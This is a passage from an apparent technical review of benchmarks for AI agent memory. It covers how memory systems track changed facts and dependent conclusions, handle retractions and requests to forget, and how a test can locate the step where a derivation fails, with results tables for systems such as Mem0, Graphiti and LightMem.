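An agent can attribute every statement to the right speaker and still make mistakes when a speaker retracts one. It may keep a claim that has lost all its support, or drop a claim that another speaker still supports. A test that covers only one of these cases would give a perfect score to an agent that always drops claims or to one that always keeps them, depending on the case.

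### Changes that the question does not mention

In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from facts that depend on one another. They drew one dependency graph with 39 entities for a user's personal life and another with 51 for a software project. A program selects entities from a graph, gives them invented values and turns them into conversations mixed with unrelated chats. The benchmark has 100 such episodes of about 35,000 tokens each.

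In one example, the user tells the agent to switch their medication to Thrynexol if their health condition changes to high blood pressure. Later, the user reports high blood pressure without mentioning medication. A Cascade question then asks for the dependent value, the current medication. An Absence question is about a fact whose parent changed when no rule gives the new value, such as a commute time after a move. The agent should recognise that the old value is now uncertain. If $v_i^*$ is the parent's new value and $\phi_v$ is the rule for the dependent fact $v$, the correct answer is

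$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(v_i^*) & \text{if there is a rule (Cascade)} \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if there is none (Absence)} \end{cases}$$

An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. Otherwise, an agent that never stored the fact could pass Absence by saying it doesn't know.

Six memory systems running on gpt-4.1-mini averaged 3% on Cascade and 1% on Absence, and none scored above 5% on either. The same systems averaged 62% when they had to repeat an unchanging fact word for word. To see where the information was lost, Jung and colleagues traced a typical Cascade failure through each system:

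| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | The message about the change ranked too low |
| Graphiti | The search returned the rule and the old value, but not the change |
| MD-flat, a single file that a model edits | The model read the file but didn't extract the entry about the change |
| Karpathy Wiki, a set of articles that a model compiles | The change was in a daily log, but the model answered from an article with the old value |
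| Embedding search | The answering model saw the change and still gave the old value |
| Mem0 | The answering model saw the change and still gave the old value |

Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change, so they failed later, when searching or answering. A question about medication has few words in common with a remark about blood pressure, so a similarity search can easily miss it. A stored link from the medication to the health condition would lead the system directly to the remark.

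Scores on Cascade stayed near zero with better prompts, deeper searches, less unrelated chat and a stronger answering model. When Jung and colleagues told the answering model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed and then give the value, embedding search rose to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence, and Mem0 rose to 12% on Cascade and 37% on Absence. They consider this a diagnosis rather than a fix, because the prompt states the procedure that the benchmark tests.

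Scores rose most when Claude Opus 4.7 maintained the MD-flat file, reaching 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence in a 20-episode test. For each dependent fact, Opus wrote an entry naming its parent, in effect keeping a derivation history in plain text. When the parent changed, Opus looked for these entries and updated the dependent values. Each episode cost $4.54, about 70 times as much as with gpt-4.1-mini. Opus didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti, which scored at most 4%, because splitting the text into short facts removed the wording that expressed the dependency.

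Updating values in place may also have erased their history. MD-flat's accuracy on questions about a fact's past values was 20% with Opus, compared with 70% with gpt-4.1-mini.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

MEME was difficult partly because of the reasoning it required, which newer models do much better. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash under three conditions.

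| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini: Cascade | GPT-4o-mini: Absence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: Cascade | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant evidence | 2% | 36% | 82% | 92% |
| The whole conversation | 4% | 9% | 48% | 24% |
| Results from the best memory system for that task | 7% | 12% | 9% | 20% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that capable models can often work out a changed state from the original messages, so a memory need not keep the state up to date. This is true if the model already has the right messages. But their system, which searches the raw conversation, scored only 4% on Cascade with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a model of this strength, the main obstacle is finding the evidence, and recorded dependencies could help with that.

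### Conclusions that fall and conclusions that survive

MEME has no questions about claims that survive a change because they have a second line of support. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) includes such claims in a benchmark of 24 criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. A program first builds a provenance graph of events, evidence and conclusions, and a language model then writes it up as dated reports. The program invalidates an item of evidence by marking it as, for example, contaminated or retracted. It then follows the graph to find which conclusions have lost their foundation and which still have independent support, so no language model is involved in determining the correct answers.

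In one test case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug. The fingerprint match is no longer valid, but the cyanide found in the mug still counts because a chemical test doesn't depend on fingerprints. One of the wrong options discards all the evidence from the mug, which catches agents that drop too much. This case tests whether an agent withdraws only the claims that relied on the fingerprints. Testing whether an agent recognizes independent support requires a claim like the launch date, which still has one line of support after another fails.

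On RECON's cascade questions, four memory systems scored between 0.49 and 0.71, while eight models that read the whole case file scored between 0.22 and 0.36. Arya also gave two models the graph instead of the written reports. The best accuracy on cascade questions with the graph was 81.8%, so an explicit record of dependencies helps greatly with this task. Across all six kinds of task, the better model answered only 54.6% of questions correctly, but these include counterfactual questions and questions about details that the graph leaves out.

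The memory systems' scores are harder to interpret because they include partial credit. Among the models that read the whole file, the best score on cascade questions was 0.36, but the best accuracy was 18.2%. People who received the relevant evidence scored 0.32, while the best memory system, Supermemory, scored 0.71. That comparison rests on ten questions, but it is a reason to doubt that Supermemory's score reflects careful tracking of dependencies. In a separate check of 200 questions, annotators flagged 13.2% as ambiguous, mostly cascade and counterfactual questions.

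### Why MEME and RECON seem to disagree

Mem0 scored 3% on MEME's Cascade task and 0.525 on RECON's. The tasks have similar names but differ in several ways:

| | MEME | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| What the question reveals | It asks for a value and doesn't mention the change | It can name the invalidated evidence and what happened to it |
| Form of the answer | A value in the agent's own words | Multiple choice for half the questions; otherwise a number, an ordering or a short text |
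| Credit | All or nothing, with correct answers required before and after | Partial credit for some formats, and zero for abstaining |
| Models that answer from memory | gpt-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged |

The wording of the questions probably matters most. A question that mentions a contaminated coffee mug provides useful search terms, and the model can infer from it that some conclusion may no longer hold. In MEME, the agent has to suspect this without such a hint. The mug question also mentions the smudged fingerprints, and the correct option is the fingerprint matches, so a careful reader could guess the answer without the case file. Arya removed 190 questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the file. Some of the remaining questions may still become easy to guess once a model has seen a few facts from the case.

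Mem0 did better when MEME's step-by-step prompt told it to look for a change, which supports this explanation. But no experiment varies one difference at a time. A tester could ask each question with and without naming the change, then score both versions for full accuracy and for partial credit.

The version that doesn't name the dependent claims is closer to ordinary use, because the vendor's email withdrawing the delivery date won't list the claims in the agent's memory that depend on it.

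### Changes that follow from common sense

In MEME, the user states each dependency. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, instead test dependencies that an agent has to infer from general knowledge. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg months later and doesn't mention cycling. There are three kinds of question:

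- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request asks for this week's commute plan and mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

Half the scenarios involve a change that spreads from one aspect of the user's life to another, as in the cycling example. On these, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 69% of direct questions, 14% of questions with a false premise and 55% of ordinary requests. It averaged 55.2% over the whole benchmark. Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, averaged 8.3%.

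Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, to see why. For direct questions, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. Earlier, when the new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

As it stores new evidence, CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks for affected memories, including those about related areas of the user's life. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% overall with CUPMem and 8.7% without it.

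*TRACE* (2026) later reported higher scores, about 90% with a Gemini model on two of the three groups of STALE's spreading changes. But a comparison method called "Static" scored 78% and 70% on the same groups, also far above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on this kind of scenario in the original STALE study, so differences in the setup or model may explain much of the improvement.

Some of the answers STALE marks as correct are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has left Portland, but the user might be travelling, so "uncertain" seems a better answer. A tester who relies on general knowledge needs to specify what the agent may assume, as Liu and Zhao do with their background assumptions.

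### What a ledger of versions adds

An agent can handle some changes by recording which value replaced which. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes P-Mem, which does this in a provenance ledger. Each fact has one current value, and the ledger keeps earlier values with links showing what replaced them. Other links connect a value to the messages that support it and to competing values.

If Ben moves the launch from 10 to 12 March and later says only that 12 March was a mistake, P-Mem can follow the link from 12 March back to 10 March. In 140 such tests, it recovered the earlier value every time it had recorded the mistaken update. A version that deleted old values never recovered it. But a system that reread the original messages succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases, so most of the benefit here comes from not deleting anything.

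The ledger helps more when a value changes repeatedly. After eight changes to an object's location, P-Mem always gave the current location, while a search over the original messages did so 25% of the time. The search results usually included the messages, but the small model Qwen3-4B couldn't put them in the right order. Its accuracy rose to 94.3% when it received them in order of arrival.

P-Mem can also use its links to remove outdated messages from search results. On 78 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, this cut the rate of outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%. It also lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 65.4%, because P-Mem sometimes removed evidence needed to answer the question.

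These links connect versions of the same fact and the messages that support them. They don't connect the delivery date to the launch date, so if the vendor withdrew the delivery date, P-Mem would have no record that the launch date might need to change. The ledger can also overstate independent support, because a message that repeats the current value adds to its support count. The count would go up even if Ben was only repeating the agent's own calculation. Qin and Lu's experiments don't use this count, but a later system that ranked claims by it would favor claims that had merely been repeated.

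### Links between different claims

No experiment removed MemIR's source links while keeping everything else the same. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to this comparison.

In the FALLOUT benchmark, an agent publishes items such as software libraries and tries to avoid unnecessary safety checks. A library passes its check only if the model it uses passes, and the model passes only if its signing key is valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key is no longer valid, and later still asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains "Library grouse v2 passed verification", which was true when the agent wrote it.

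Their system, Tether, adds to each verdict a list of the exact items it depends on. Before the agent reads its memories, ordinary code follows these lists through the entire store and marks a verdict as unsettled if any underlying item has failed or has a newer version. The agent never sees the lists. Otherwise, the memory works like the plain store of separate facts in the table below.

| Memory system | Share of items published despite an earlier failure in their chain |
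|---|---|
| Separate facts without links | 62% |
| Mem0 | 42% |
| A-Mem | 8.9% |
| Graphiti | 8.7% |
| Tether | 0.3% |

With A-Mem and Graphiti, the agent was safer mainly because it rechecked most items, which removes much of the benefit of remembering the verdicts. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because it also dropped verdicts that were still good.

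This success depends on recording the dependencies correctly. Tether's writing model recorded 99.8% of the dependencies when the user stated them in the same session as the verdicts. When the dependencies came in separate sessions, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the affected items.

FALLOUT also covers only the simpler kind of dependency, in which an item needs all of its supporting items. Tether's rule would mark the launch date as unsettled after the vendor's withdrawal, even though Ben's statement still supports it.

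*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph, a system that labels how strongly one claim depends on another. For each possible link, a language model judges whether the dependent claim would still hold if the premise did not. It labels the link "strict" if the claim would fail, "weak" if the premise contributes but the claim would not definitely fail, and "none" if the premise makes no difference. When a premise later fails, the system drops the dependent claim only if the link is strict and no independent support remains.

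On 50 test cases, StateGraph identified affected claims better than a reimplementation of CUPMem. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included claims, it led by 6.9 percentage points for claims one step from the change and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and say that larger independent tests are needed.

Labelling each link separately can still cause errors. If StateGraph checks the link between the delivery date and the launch date while Ben's statement is available, it will label the link "weak", because the launch date would still have support without the delivery date. If Ben then withdraws his statement and the vendor withdraws the delivery date, StateGraph would, according to its published rules, mark the launch date as uncertain but not continue to claims that depend on it, such as a venue booking,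 unless it had checked the link again. A record of the witnesses {e1, e2} and {e3} avoids this problem because it shows directly that no support is left.

### When a user asks the agent to forget

After a request to forget something, the tester checks whether anyone could still recover the information, even if it is true, whereas after a correction the tester checks whether a claim is still supported. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that forgetting usually affects only one copy of a record and leaves summaries made from it intact. Another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), lists reliable removal of such derived claims as an open question.

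Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in users' messages and had a model summarize the key facts from each conversation. They then deleted the codes from memory in several ways and tried to extract them from the agent. The table shows how often the agent revealed them.

| What they deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
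|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original message | 21% | 22% |
| The code in the original message and in the summary | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the code only from the original message had no measurable effect. The rates were low even without deletion because most summaries had left the code out. The code was gone when the system also rewrote the summaries, removed the code from them or replaced it with a redaction mark. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the deletion test on only 50 conversations, and they acknowledge that real deletion requests usually concern facts that a summary can paraphrase. A text search can find every copy of a random code, but finding every paraphrase of a diagnosis is much harder without links to its source.

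A secret can also survive when nothing in memory states it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, give the example of a user who wants the agent to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Separate messages about the contract, the firm's owner and the couple's relationship can still reveal it. The benchmark has 456 such secrets, and the researchers identified every minimal set of messages that implies each one. These sets are witnesses. If $D$ is the set of messages that state the secret and $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of witnesses among the other messages, deleting the set $X$ is enough when

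$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \;\text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The deletion must therefore remove every direct statement of the secret and at least one message from each witness. The average secret has about 16 witnesses, but they overlap so much that deleting three well-chosen messages removes at least one from every witness.

Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. After they deleted only the direct statements, a model given all the surviving evidence could still recover 85% to 99% of the secrets. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results, which lowered recovery to between 39% and 76%. The search was the main weakness because it often missed messages that were about the same people or firms but worded differently from the request.

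When the agents relied on their own searches after this cleanup, they revealed only 4% to 33% of the secrets. A tester who only asks the agent would therefore greatly underestimate how much is left. The tester also needs to give a model all the surviving evidence, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Systems that follow source links can delete claims that still have enough support or keep claims that no longer do. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that counts each derived item's remaining sources and deletes the item when none remain. This protects summaries that other sources still support but, like Zep's rule for deleting facts, it can keep a claim whose remaining source is not enough to support it alone. A surviving summary may also still contain the deleted information, so the system has to rewrite it.

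The safest approach is to delete every memory whose writer could have seen the deleted message, but this can remove far too much. In an experiment in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), forgetting a random 1% of messages under this rule erased 74.8% of all derived memories. If each message has probability $p$ of being deleted and a memory's writer could draw on $f$ messages, the memory survives with probability of about

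$$(1-p)^f$$

With $p = 0.01$, a memory written with 100 messages in context has about a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for one written with four. In another test, shrinking the writer's context from an average of 126.2 messages to 3.8 cut the share of memories lost from 64.4% to 3.9%.

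## Can a test find the step where a derivation fails?

An agent that gives the wrong launch date may have missed the vendor's email, lost Ana's rule or miscounted the working days. These faults need different repairs but can produce the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, a tester needs the correct value for every intermediate step. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that supplies these values, using witnesses and derivation graphs from database theory.

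They first ran a small comparison on conversations from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Alongside each original question, they asked one about a derived state, a fact that follows by rules from several records but appears in none of them. In one conversation, Nate mentions games he plays and tournaments he enters. To suggest a game he could play to relax, the agent has to list the games he has played and remove those he played in tournaments. Mem0's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the original questions to 33.3% on the new ones. The same answering model reached 86.7% on the new questions when given the whole conversation, and 100% when given the correct intermediate lists.

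### Counting Vera's trips

Each event in MemDerive has a date, a text and a symbolic version of the claims in that text. The memory system reads only the text, while a program calculates the correct answer from the symbols. In the paper's main example, the question is how many of Vera's 2026 business trips go outside her home country.

| Event | Month | Content |
|---|---|---|
| t1, t2 | January | Ashfell and Corby are cities in Corvia |
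| t3, t4 | January | Lunmar is in Meleth, and Halewick is in Drossel |
| t5 | January | Vera is based in Ashfell |
| t6 | February | Trip-Anser goes to Lunmar |
| t7 | March | Trip-Grus goes to Halewick |
| t8 | April | Trip-Ibex goes to Halewick |
| t9 | June | Vera's 2026 trips are these three and no others |
| t10 | July | Trip-Grus goes to Corby instead |
| t11 | August | A chat remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk |

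Three rules connect these facts to the answer. They are written in Datalog, a logic language in which the left side of a rule holds whenever the right side does.

```
country(T, N)  ← dest(T, C), cityIn(C, N)
home(P, N)     ← basedIn(P, C), cityIn(C, N)
outside(P, T)  ← trip(P, T), country(T, N), home(P, M), N ≠ M
```

The program keeps the newest version of each fact, so Corby replaces Halewick as the destination of Trip-Grus. It then applies the rules until nothing new follows. Vera's home country is Corvia and two of the trips go to other countries, so the answer is two.

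The only witness for this answer contains all eleven events except the outdated booking (t7) and the chat remark (t11). It includes Corby's country because the count depends on ruling out Trip-Grus. It also includes t9 because, without a complete list, Vera might have a fourth trip. Before t9 arrives, the correct answer is "unknown", even though three foreign trips are already visible.

The witness shows when the answer loses its support, but not what the new answer is. If someone withdrew t10, the Halewick booking would apply again and the count would be three. The program therefore recalculates the answer for each date on which a tester asks the question.

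The full benchmark has 4,692 events and 1,503 questions about travel, shopping and university degrees. The median witness has three events and the largest has 69. Invented names replace all recognisable ones, so a model can't answer from its training. Some questions share their key words only with irrelevant records. For example, the full version of the trip question asks about travel "abroad", a word that appears only in irrelevant records such as t11.

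### Citations with more than one valid derivation

The answering model also cites the events behind its answer. For a given question, let $C$ be the set of cited events and $S$ the set of all events that contribute to some derivation. Gao and colleagues define citation precision as the share of cited events that contribute:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap S|}{|C|}$$

Citation recall is the share of a witness that the citations cover, taken for whichever witness $w$ they cover best:

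$$\text{recall} = \max_{w} \frac{|C \cap w|}{|w|}$$

Recall uses the best-matching witness because an answer can have several valid derivations. The launch date has two witnesses, the calculation {e1, e2} and Ben's message {e3}, so an agent that cites only Ben's message has a precision and recall of 1. If the answer key contained only the calculation, the same answer would have a recall of 0 despite being well supported. Precision counts every event in any derivation as relevant, so citing all three messages does not lower it.

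Gao and colleagues also report the share of questions with a correct answer and with precision and recall both at 0.5 or above. This threshold is too loose to test sufficiency, which would require a recall of 1. An agent that gives the correct launch date but cites only the vendor's email passes with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, even though the email doesn't give a launch date. Neither score tests independence, because the citations are a flat list.

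### Accuracy, and how much text each system supplies

The experiment compared Mem0 and LightMem with Cognee, which links extracted information in a graph, and MemoryOS, which stores memories at several levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning mode off, answered from the text each system supplied.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Results from the four memory systems | 30.41–48.30% |
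| Results from a keyword search (BM25) | 58.28% |
| The full history | 79.84% |
| Only the supporting events | 96.01% |

The last row shows that the model can answer nearly all the questions when it has the right evidence. The memory systems did worst when ten or more events supported the answer, scoring 14.77% to 26.85%, compared with 73.19% to 93.48% when only one event did.

Mem0 was the best of the four, but it trailed keyword search partly because keyword search returned more text. Each system returned 15 items, and each keyword search item was by default a whole session. In a separate comparison on 400 questions, Gao and colleagues gave every system the same limit on text. Mem0's score levelled off at 77.25% from 8,000 tokens, and keyword search reached 78.75% at 16,000. They describe the gap as persistent, but it is a difference of six questions. Selection still matters, since the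 supporting events took up only 712 tokens on average.

On LongMemEval, the order was reversed, with Mem0 at 84.00% and keyword search at 78.60%. A developer who chose a memory system by that score could therefore pick one that does worse on derived state. The order on LongMemEval also depends on the setup. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 57.0% for Mem0 and 78.0% for a search of the raw turns with a stronger embedding model.

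### Following a wrong answer down the graph

For each question, MemDerive records a graph that runs from the answer through the intermediate states to the events. In Vera's case, the count depends on the set of foreign trips, which depends on her home country and the country of each trip. A tester can turn each of these states into its own question, called a state probe.

The answering model answers each probe twice, first with only the text that the system retrieved for the question one level up (the inherited context), and then with the results of a new search for the probe itself (the targeted context).

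To find where a derivation fails, the tester starts at the wrong answer and follows wrong states downwards in the inherited context. Let $i(u \mid v)$ be 1 if the model gets state $u$ right from the text retrieved for $v$, and 0 otherwise. The search stops at a wrong state $v$ when

$$i(u \mid v) = 1 \quad \text{for every input } u \text{ of } v$$

At that point the inputs are right and the state is wrong, so the error can't have come from below. The targeted context then determines the type of failure:

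| Failure | Result of asking about the state directly |
|---|---|
| Not gathered | The answer is right, so the system can supply the state but didn't do so when it was needed |
| Not retrievable | The answer is wrong, and the state is a recorded fact or rule |
| Wrongly derived | The answer is wrong, and the state has to be worked out from inputs that were right |

Suppose a system wrongly answers that Vera has three foreign trips. The error traces back to the country it gives for Trip-Grus, Drossel, and then to two wrong inputs. When asked directly where Trip-Grus is going, the system still answers Halewick, so the new booking is not retrievable. When asked directly where Corby is, it correctly answers Corvia, so that fact was retrievable but not gathered.

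A wrong input may not have caused the wrong answer, so Gao and colleagues also rebuild the answer from the bottom up. They first use the system's own answers to the direct questions. In this example, that fails because the system still has the wrong destination. They then replace the remaining wrong facts with correct ones, and the count becomes two.

The table gives the results for keyword search and the four memory systems. The last five columns are shares of each system's wrong answers, and one wrong answer can involve several failures.

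| System | Facts right when asked directly | Rules right when asked directly | Not gathered | Not retrievable | Wrongly derived | Repaired with own answers | Repaired with correct facts and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94% | 92% | 67% | 62% | 38% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 90% | 17% | 78% | 56% | 22% | 33% | 39% |
| Cognee | 93% | 84% | 70% | 57% | 30% | 52% | 65% |
| MemoryOS | 80% | 76% | 85% | 65% | 15% | 35% | 50% |
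| LightMem | 56% | 8% | 61% | 83% | 9% | 9% | 48% |

The shares of wrong answers are consistent with a sample of about 40 questions, with each system wrong on roughly half, so small differences between systems mean little. The broad pattern is clearer. In every system except LightMem, the most common failure is that the system can return a fact when asked for it directly but doesn't retrieve it for a question that depends on it. Gao and colleagues recommend splitting such questions into separate requests for the facts they depend on.

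Long and colleagues found that the main problem was using evidence rather than retrieving it. The two results are compatible because Long and colleagues' search only had to find the session containing one fact, whereas the trip count needs nine events together.

Lost rules don't explain most of Mem0's errors in this sample, even though its 17% on rules looks like the most serious loss (in the launch example, it would be like remembering the delivery date but not Ana's five-day rule). Supplying every missing fact and rule raised the share of repaired answers only from 33% to 39%. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to how the states are combined. But the repair procedure may add errors of its own, because the model recalculates one step at a time. When the model received all the supporting events at once in the main experiment, it was right 96.01% of the time.

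### The limits of judging from outside

MemDerive infers missing connections from each memory system's answers, without inspecting the links in the store. The 17% could mean that Mem0 discarded the rules when it extracted facts, or that it stored them but its search didn't find them. Gao and colleagues blame extraction, which is plausible, but the probes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

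Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that external behaviour can't show which stage failed, so they examine the model's internal circuits instead. In their example, a small model overwrites a fact about a user's car with an unrelated hiking preference, and the damage appears only when someone later asks about the car. MemDerive shows that well-chosen questions can at least narrow down the cause.

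Inspecting the stored memories would narrow down the failing step further, as AgingBench does with a perfect search over the agent's own memory. Zhou and colleagues traced the supporting turns to the memories made from them and gave those memories to the answering model. Two of their six systems came close to the result with raw turns, but the other four stayed well below it, which suggests that they lost information when writing the memories. The same check on MemDerive's rules would show whether Mem0 had stored them.

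Good answers don't prove that the links exist, either, because a memory with no record of dependencies can pass if its search is good enough. A memory with perfect links can also fail if its search ignores them. The citations can't establish that the record is accurate, because the answering model chooses them when it answers, possibly long after the system wrote the memory.

The diagnosis also follows one derivation at a time. Suppose the graph for the launch date contained only the calculation, and the agent had lost both the vendor's email and Ben's message. The diagnosis would point to the email, although recovering Ben's message alone would repair the answer.

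### Answers that should change, and answers that should not

To test maintenance, Gao and colleagues asked 132 questions at five checkpoints, after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each history. At each checkpoint the systems added the new events to their existing memory. Let $c_j(q)$ be 1 if a system answers $q$ correctly at checkpoint $j$, and let $d_j(q)$ be 1 if the correct answer has changed since the previous checkpoint. Then

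$$\text{Refresh} = \frac{\sum_{q,j} d_j(q)\, c_{j-1}(q)\, c_j(q)}{\sum_{q,j} d_j(q)\, c_{j-1}(q)}$$

$$\text{Preservation} = \frac{\sum_{q,j} (1 - d_j(q))\, c_{j-1}(q)\, c_j(q)}{\sum_{q,j} (1 - d_j(q))\, c_{j-1}(q)}$$

The preservation and refresh rates count only cases where the system's previous answer was right, because otherwise it has no correct answer to maintain. Reporting both rates exposes a system that never changes its answers, since it would score 100% on preservation and zero on refresh.

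A change is explicit if a new event in the witness contains the new answer, and implicit otherwise. The Corby booking is an implicit change because it contains a hotel, not the number of foreign trips. Moving the vendor's delivery to 5 March would also implicitly change the calculated launch date.

| Method | Explicit changes refreshed | Implicit changes refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Four memory systems together | 82.4% | 41.1% |
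| Mem0 | 90% | 56% |
| Keyword search over sessions | 75% | 61% |
| Keyword search over single events | 78% | 37% |
| Supporting events supplied | 100% | 99% |

There were 18 explicit and 88 implicit changes, and each rate excludes those where the system's previous answer was wrong, so the explicit figures rest on very few cases. The difference between the two kinds is still large, and it is consistent with MEME's low scores on changes that the question doesn't mention. Searching the original records doesn't guarantee a current answer, since keyword search over single events refreshed fewer implicit changes than Mem0 did.

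The memory systems preserved 91.03% to 92.86% of unchanged answers. This rate covers both answers that no new event affected and answers that lost one line of support but kept another, so it doesn't show whether a system would keep the launch date based on Ben's word after the vendor's withdrawal.

### Why not derive everything afresh?

If stored conclusions go out of date, an agent could keep only the raw log and work out each answer when someone asks. It would then not lose rules in an extraction step or keep old conclusions after their sources change.

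Recent comparisons give this design good support. Zhou and colleagues found that none of six memory systems, in their original configurations, beat the best search of raw history on either of two benchmarks. On LongMemEval, building the memory for one conversation took from 6 minutes to more than 3.5 hours, while the raw search needed no model calls to prepare. When Bao and colleagues changed Mem0 to only add memories, never updating or deleting them, its LoCoMo score rose from 67.36% to 69.42%. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent left with only its abstract lessons, without the raw episodes, did no better than one with no memory.

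Keyword search shifts the cost to answering. In MemDerive, answering all the questions with it cost $73.55, or about five cents each. The memory systems cost $9.13 to $37.67 for answering, plus $0.31 to $2.57 for building the memory. Putting the entire history in the prompt also gets expensive with repeated use. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) calculates that, for a history of about 100,000 tokens, a fact-based memory is cheaper by the tenth turn and saves about 26% by the twentieth, even with a 90% discount on repeated input.

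Searching more thoroughly also takes time. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, keep complete histories and train a model to search them repeatedly until it has found enough evidence. On LoCoMo, it typically needed three rounds and took 13.81 seconds per question, after 79.53 seconds to organise the history. It scored 52.09 for word overlap with the reference answers, against 43.37 for ordinary retrieval. Repeated search could help gather facts that a single search misses, but Yan and colleagues did not test it on MemDerive's questions.

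Deriving afresh also still requires gathering the evidence, which is the hard part. In MemDerive, 67% of the wrong answers from keyword search involved something it could have found but didn't gather. Deriving afresh also handles repeated changes poorly. Even when Qin and Lu numbered the retrieved messages in order of arrival, accuracy after eight changes was only 64.3%, compared with 100% for their ledger, though they used a small model and artificial updates. But on LongMemEval's update questions, answering from the stored values alone scored 52.6%, compared with 69.2% for reading the original turns, because the model that wrote those values missed changes that users mentioned in passing.

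Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents may need to store derived state explicitly, since the models they tested often failed to work it out even from a full history. Stronger reasoning weakens that argument, because turning on the answering model's reasoning mode on MemDerive raised accuracy with the full history from 80.00% to 93.25%.

An agent can use more than one design. *Mnemon* (2026) keeps each session as it happened and builds an index that points to the original records without replacing them. A memory could add stored conclusions in the same way, each with its witnesses, and recalculate them from the log when a source changes. Gao and colleagues recommend recording rules, versions and dependencies for this purpose, but did not build such a system.

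Whether a stored conclusion is worth maintaining depends on how often the agent uses it and how often its sources change. *MemForest* (2026) estimates that maintaining a summary of one person or thing uses fewer tokens than deriving it again for each request once the summary has served about 12 requests that each cover eight sessions. Maintaining a launch date that the agent consults every day would soon save tokens, but maintaining a count of Vera's foreign trips that someone needs once a year probably would not.

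## How should a complete evaluation be built and scored?

No published test measures all seven properties, but separate benchmarks already contain most of the parts. The protocol below is a proposal for combining them:

1. Specify the facts, sources and dependencies, and have a program calculate every witness.
2. Have a language model turn the specification into matched histories that differ in one detail.
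3. Let the memory system consolidate each history several times.
4. Read the stored records where the system exposes them, and question the agent where it doesn't.
5. Withdraw or alter one source at a time, starting each time from a fresh copy of the memory.
6. Score each property separately.

### Facts before text

Most memory benchmarks extract their answer keys from existing conversations, which introduces errors. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key.

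Spencer first has a program write a "life script" for an invented user, which gives each fact a period of validity, a typical rate of change and a channel, such as a chat or a received email. A language model turns each scripted event into a chat or an email, and a checker confirms that every planted fact appears in the text. The program generates the questions from the script. Finally, a model that can read the whole history tries to answer each question, and Spencer discards the questions it fails. The model failed five of 220, each time because the only evidence came from a third party and the model declined to state it as fact.

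Spencer asked the same kinds of question after three, six and nine weeks of history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of limited size, edited by a model | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Embedding search | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Graph that records who made each claim | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Graph and summary combined | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
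| Whole history in the prompt | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |

The summary beat the graph by five points at week 3 but trailed it by 12 at week 9. The summary had to discard old material to stay within its size limit, and its accuracy on the earliest facts fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose to 100%. A three-week test would therefore have favoured the wrong design for a long-lived assistant. A test of persistence needs to run until systems with a size limit have started to discard material.

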